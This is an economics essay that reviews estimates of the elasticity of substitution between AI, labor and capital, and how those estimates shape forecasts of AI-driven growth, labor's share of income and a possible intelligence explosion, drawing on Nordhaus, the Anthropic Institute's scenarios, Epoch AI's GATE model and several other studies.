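Estimates of σ from national accounts and company records reflect a period when machines did some tasks and people did the rest. A comment in an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper argues that such data could not show any sign of a singularity caused by AI, because growth would look ordinary until AI could improve itself and would take off only then. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, contains a more economic version of the objection. Earlier technologies replaced people at particular tasks, but AI may eventually do all of them, which would make it a perfect substitute for every kind of labor.

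A defender of the historical estimates can answer that σ summarizes how firms, customers and inventors reorganize when an input becomes cheaper, not what a particular machine can do, and that estimates covering several decades already include a lot of automation. If AI makes reorganizing much easier, the effect should be visible in factor shares. Trammell and Korinek expect fully automated production to dramatically raise growth and lower labor's share, both of which have been roughly stable.

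### Would factor shares reveal the change?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The elasticity between tasks, σ, remains 0.5 throughout, and labor's share falls because machines take over tasks.

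A two-input CES function cannot explain this fall at any σ. In the scenario, capital per employed worker ends up 71 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the ratio of capital's share to labor's rises by 82 percent. Even if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, the function would raise that ratio by only 71 percent. The defender is therefore right that a transformation would show up in factor shares, but an estimate of σ made beforehand would not have predicted it.

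Even fast automation would leave early signs if it were gradual. The claim that nothing would be visible in advance holds only if AI goes very quickly from doing little to doing nearly everything. With unemployment left out, the equations for the extreme scenario put labor's share at 58.6 percent at the start of 2027 and 56.1 percent a year later. That fall of 2.5 points in one year would stand out, because the American labor share took about four decades after 1980 to fall a little over four points. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing. Unrelated economic shocks could still obscure the early signs.

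### Compute and researchers at AI laboratories

The most direct estimate for AI concerns AI research, not the whole economy. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether AI could accelerate its own development without more chips. Suppose AI systems can do a researcher's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems, which then find better algorithms. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if the supply is fixed, additional researchers may have little available for theirs.

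Let A now stand for the quality of algorithms, K for the computing power available for experiments and L for cognitive labor, both human and artificial. Algorithms improve according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

where F is a CES function and θ is a constant. If φ is below one, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below one, doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace of discovery. With K fixed and L growing along with A, the condition for explosive improvement depends on σ:

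| σ between compute and cognitive labor | Condition for explosive improvement |
|---|---|
| Above one | φ + λ > 1 |
| One | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is compute's weight in research |
| Below one | φ > 1 |

*GATE* cites an estimate of about 1.25 for λ/(1 − φ) in software. At that value, algorithms improve explosively if σ is above one. If σ equals one, they do so only if compute's weight is below 20 percent. If σ is below one, explosive improvement would require φ to exceed one, and then human researchers could cause it without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

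One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The regression is of the log of research compute per employee on the log of wages relative to the price of compute, with a separate constant for each company. The slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method of calculation, so compute and labor look like strong substitutes.

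In another version, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so experiments become more expensive as models grow, even though each unit of computing becomes cheaper. With training compute added as a control, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for fixed proportions.

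Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio everywhere. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of experiments never changed. Research compute then cancels out of the regression that controls for training compute, so the −0.10 only measures how the number of employees varied with prices at a given amount of training compute.

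The estimate of 2.58 has the same weakness as Nordhaus's regressions without a trend, because it attributes the entire increase in compute per employee to cheaper compute. AI companies also bought more compute because they found that larger models work better. If reasons other than price account for more than about 61 percent of the increase that the regression attributes to prices, σ is below one.

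Models of AI research therefore still have to assume a value for the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets the elasticity between compute and scientists at one in its main model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, but it counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments. It therefore cannot address the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu examine.

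A precise estimate here would help predict how fast A rises, but it would not be the σ in Nordhaus's condition. The effect on output would still depend on how easily AI replaces other inputs in producing goods and services.

### AI and workers

For AI and workers, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an elasticity between tasks of 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 4.4. The estimate relies almost entirely on one imprecise statistic, the decline in the wage premium for education. It is too imprecise to rule out any value that economists have proposed.

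Spending data show substitution more clearly but do not give an elasticity. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company, for firms that hired freelancers through online marketplaces before ChatGPT's release. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

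Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had not. Among the most reliant firms, each $1 drop in freelance spending was associated with $0.03 more spending on AI. In the next group, the figure was $0.30. However, freelance spending in the most reliant group fell by 15 percentage points while AI spending rose by 0.8 points, which suggests about $0.05 rather than $0.03. These firms already had unusually high freelance spending in late 2021, so part of the later fall may have had nothing to do with AI. The data also omit the cost of employees who set up and check AI systems.

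A replacement rate of $0.03 measures how much cheaper AI is at the work it takes over, but not how strongly firms respond to its price. If AI did exactly the work the freelancers used to do, firms kept the savings instead of ordering more of that work. That would suggest that AI substitutes easily for freelancers within these tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and everything else is low.

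Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, also distinguish direct replacement from its indirect effects. They measured how exposed tasks were to AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023, and found that demand for labor later fell in the more exposed tasks. Whether demand falls for an occupation as a whole depends partly on how easily its workers can shift their time to other tasks.

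Applying the price-and-share formula to national spending on AI gives a rough estimate of σ. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. If the growth rates were exactly 140 and 2,000 percent, the price of a unit of AI output fell by almost 90 percent a year. If other spending grew 5 percent a year and other prices 3 percent, σ between AI and everything else would be about 1.4.

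Like other estimates from an investment boom, this one rests on the assumption that lower prices caused all the new spending. If other factors alone would have raised AI's share of spending by a factor of more than 2.3 a year, σ would be below one.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Forecasters have to choose an elasticity. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios cover much of that range, although they all use the same elasticity.

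In the model of Korinek and colleagues, output combines "task instances", such as the review of one contract, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Labor and capital are perfect substitutes within an instance. But an AI-reviewed contract and a human-reviewed one are separate instances, so the elasticity between them is also 0.5. This is an odd assumption, since many customers would switch to a much cheaper AI review. The model includes such switching only through the assumed share of instances that AI takes over.

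The value of 0.5 comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who relied on Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations, so it is not an estimate for AI. Korinek and colleagues note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. The scenarios differ in how much of this work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves:

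| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
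| GDP relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher.

Growth of 15 percent is below Nordhaus's 20 percent marker, and the model cannot produce a singularity. AI already does almost half of all cognitive work by 2030 in this scenario, and the model has no robots to automate the rest of the economy. Faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Growth would have to slow once AI had taken over the remaining cognitive tasks, unless it also became much better at the tasks it already did.

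The scenario also requires enough investment to make the capital stock 56 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. At the model's capital-to-output ratio of 3.5, the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP, and firms have to build nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. This extra investment averages more than half of GDP each year, whereas all investment in information equipment and software was 4.5 percent of GDP in 2025.

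Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in its rental price, instead of modeling saving. They acknowledge that this is a larger increase than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but justify it by pointing out that companies can build computing capacity within a year or two and finance it worldwide. If capital responds only a third as strongly, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below its path without AI instead of 10 percent above it.

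### Changing σ alone

The paper's exact solution allows σ to vary while every other assumption of the extreme scenario stays fixed. It assumes that displaced workers move to new jobs immediately and omits the small effect of faster research.

| Elasticity between tasks | GDP in 2030 relative to no AI | GDP growth per year | Labor's share | Average wage relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +42% | 19% | 44.6% | +5% |
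| 0.5 | +43% | 19% | 44.6% | +7% |
| 1 | +50% | 22% | 43.8% | +9% |
| 1.5 | +60% | 25% | 42.2% | +12% |
| 2 | +72% | 29% | 40.0% | +15% |

With σ at 0.5, GDP is 43 percent higher, compared with 32 percent higher in the full model. This gap comes almost entirely from the time displaced workers need to find new work, and it is much larger than the effect of lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3.

Adoption matters even more. If firms used AI for 20 percent of the instances it could affect, instead of 60 percent, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be only 12 percent. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults and converted each person's expectations about AI into inputs for the model, with the elasticity fixed at 0.5. The implied gains in GDP by 2030 differed by about as much, ranging from 3 to 19 percent for the middle half of respondents.

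σ has little effect up to 2030 because people still do 73 percent of the work that they did before AI. Over a longer period it becomes decisive. Suppose AI did all cognitive work at no cost, displaced workers moved to other jobs and the return on capital stayed constant. Output would rise fourfold at σ = 0.3, sevenfold at 0.5 and about 18,000-fold at 0.9. At one or above, it would have no limit.

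### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, although they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. Moll has bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

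Their baseline is close to the 5.4 percent growth in the substantial scenario. An elasticity of 0.5 is therefore compatible with both their view and growth of 15 percent, so σ cannot explain the difference between the two.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Over that time, income doubles with growth of 4.7 percent a year and increases tenfold with growth of 16.6 percent. With an assumed elasticity, one can calculate how much human work would have to become free to reach a given growth rate. The table is based on growth of 2 percent without AI, a constant return on capital, and displaced workers doing as well in their new jobs as in their old ones.

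| Growth for 15 years | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% a year | 30% | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| 16.6% a year | 87% | 75% | 63% | 18% |

For elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5, the disagreement is about whether AI will take over roughly a fifth or about two thirds of human work in 15 years. Only an elasticity close to one would make double-digit growth possible with limited automation.

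Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

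Only the assumption about spending directly concerns an elasticity. It fails if automated goods and human services are gross complements, as in Baumol's cost disease. A high σ would not guarantee fast automation or willingness to invest.

However, a short burst of growth does not require everything on the list. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth without explosive research, even though the model's equations imply that the tasks AI takes over fall from about 16 to 12 percent of spending. The list is more convincing as requirements for growth that stays above 10 percent for many years, because each complementary task that people still do becomes a larger obstacle as automation proceeds.

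### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* combines three elasticities. AI and people are perfect substitutes in tasks that AI can do. The elasticity between tasks is below one, and users can choose its value. All tasks together form a composite T, which combines with ordinary capital K and a fixed input F, such as land, at an elasticity of one:

$$Y = A\,T^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* makes the same assumption about ordinary capital, which it combines with a bundle of AI and labor. To justify this, it cites Karabarbounis and Neiman for a stable capital share, although their research documented a worldwide fall in labor's share.

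Jerbashian estimates an elasticity of 0.75 between traditional capital and other inputs in Europe, which suggests that an elasticity of one is too high. But with the shares and saving rate from the earlier example, a value of 0.75 would still permit long-run growth of more than 100 percent a year. Traditional capital would hold growth below 10 percent a year only if the elasticity were around 0.3 or less.

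Before full automation, growth depends on both the elasticity between tasks and how freely workers can move between them. If AI could do half of all tasks in unlimited quantities, T would rise twice as much if all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks as it would if none could. *GATE* assumes free movement by default, which it describes as a relatively aggressive assumption. After full automation, the elasticity between tasks no longer limits growth, as in other task models.

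The date of full automation depends on other parameters. By default, *GATE* assumes that training an AI able to do every task takes about 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for better algorithms. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. Users can set the requirement anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. If training compute grows by a factor of 100,000 per decade, the trend the paper cites, it would take 16 years to grow from the lower limit to the upper one, or less with better algorithms.

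The model also makes rapid investment expensive, because chip factories take about two years to build. Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges more easily in the model than they expected, and that the results justify much larger investments in AI. Their finding applies to AI that eventually automates all labor, whereas the Anthropic Institute's scenarios stop at 2030 and leave manual work to people.

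### An elasticity from 1.5 to 10

Yango treats AI as a separate kind of capital that combines with labor, and varies the elasticity of substitution between them from 1.5 to 10. An improvement in AI raises output at every value. It raises wages only if the elasticity is below 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income, and lowers them if the elasticity is higher. If α is one third, the threshold is three.

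The turning point follows from the production function. With Z for the combined work of AI and people, and ordinary capital and labor held fixed, the wage is proportional to

$$Z^{\,1/\sigma-\alpha}$$

More AI raises Z, which raises the wage only if 1/σ is greater than α. But if investment later restores the original ratio of ordinary capital to output, the −α term drops out, and more AI raises wages at any finite elasticity. The turning point at σ = 1/α therefore applies only until ordinary capital catches up.

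Yango considers an elasticity above the turning point implausible given standard estimates. This is reasonable for capital and labor as a whole, but those estimates do not measure how well AI replaces people.

Nordhaus assumes that information capital keeps improving forever, so in his model every elasticity from 1.5 to 10 would eventually make growth accelerate without limit. In Yango's simulations, output jumps and then gradually returns to its old path, because the improvement in AI is temporary. The two models therefore produce different growth paths even at the same elasticity.
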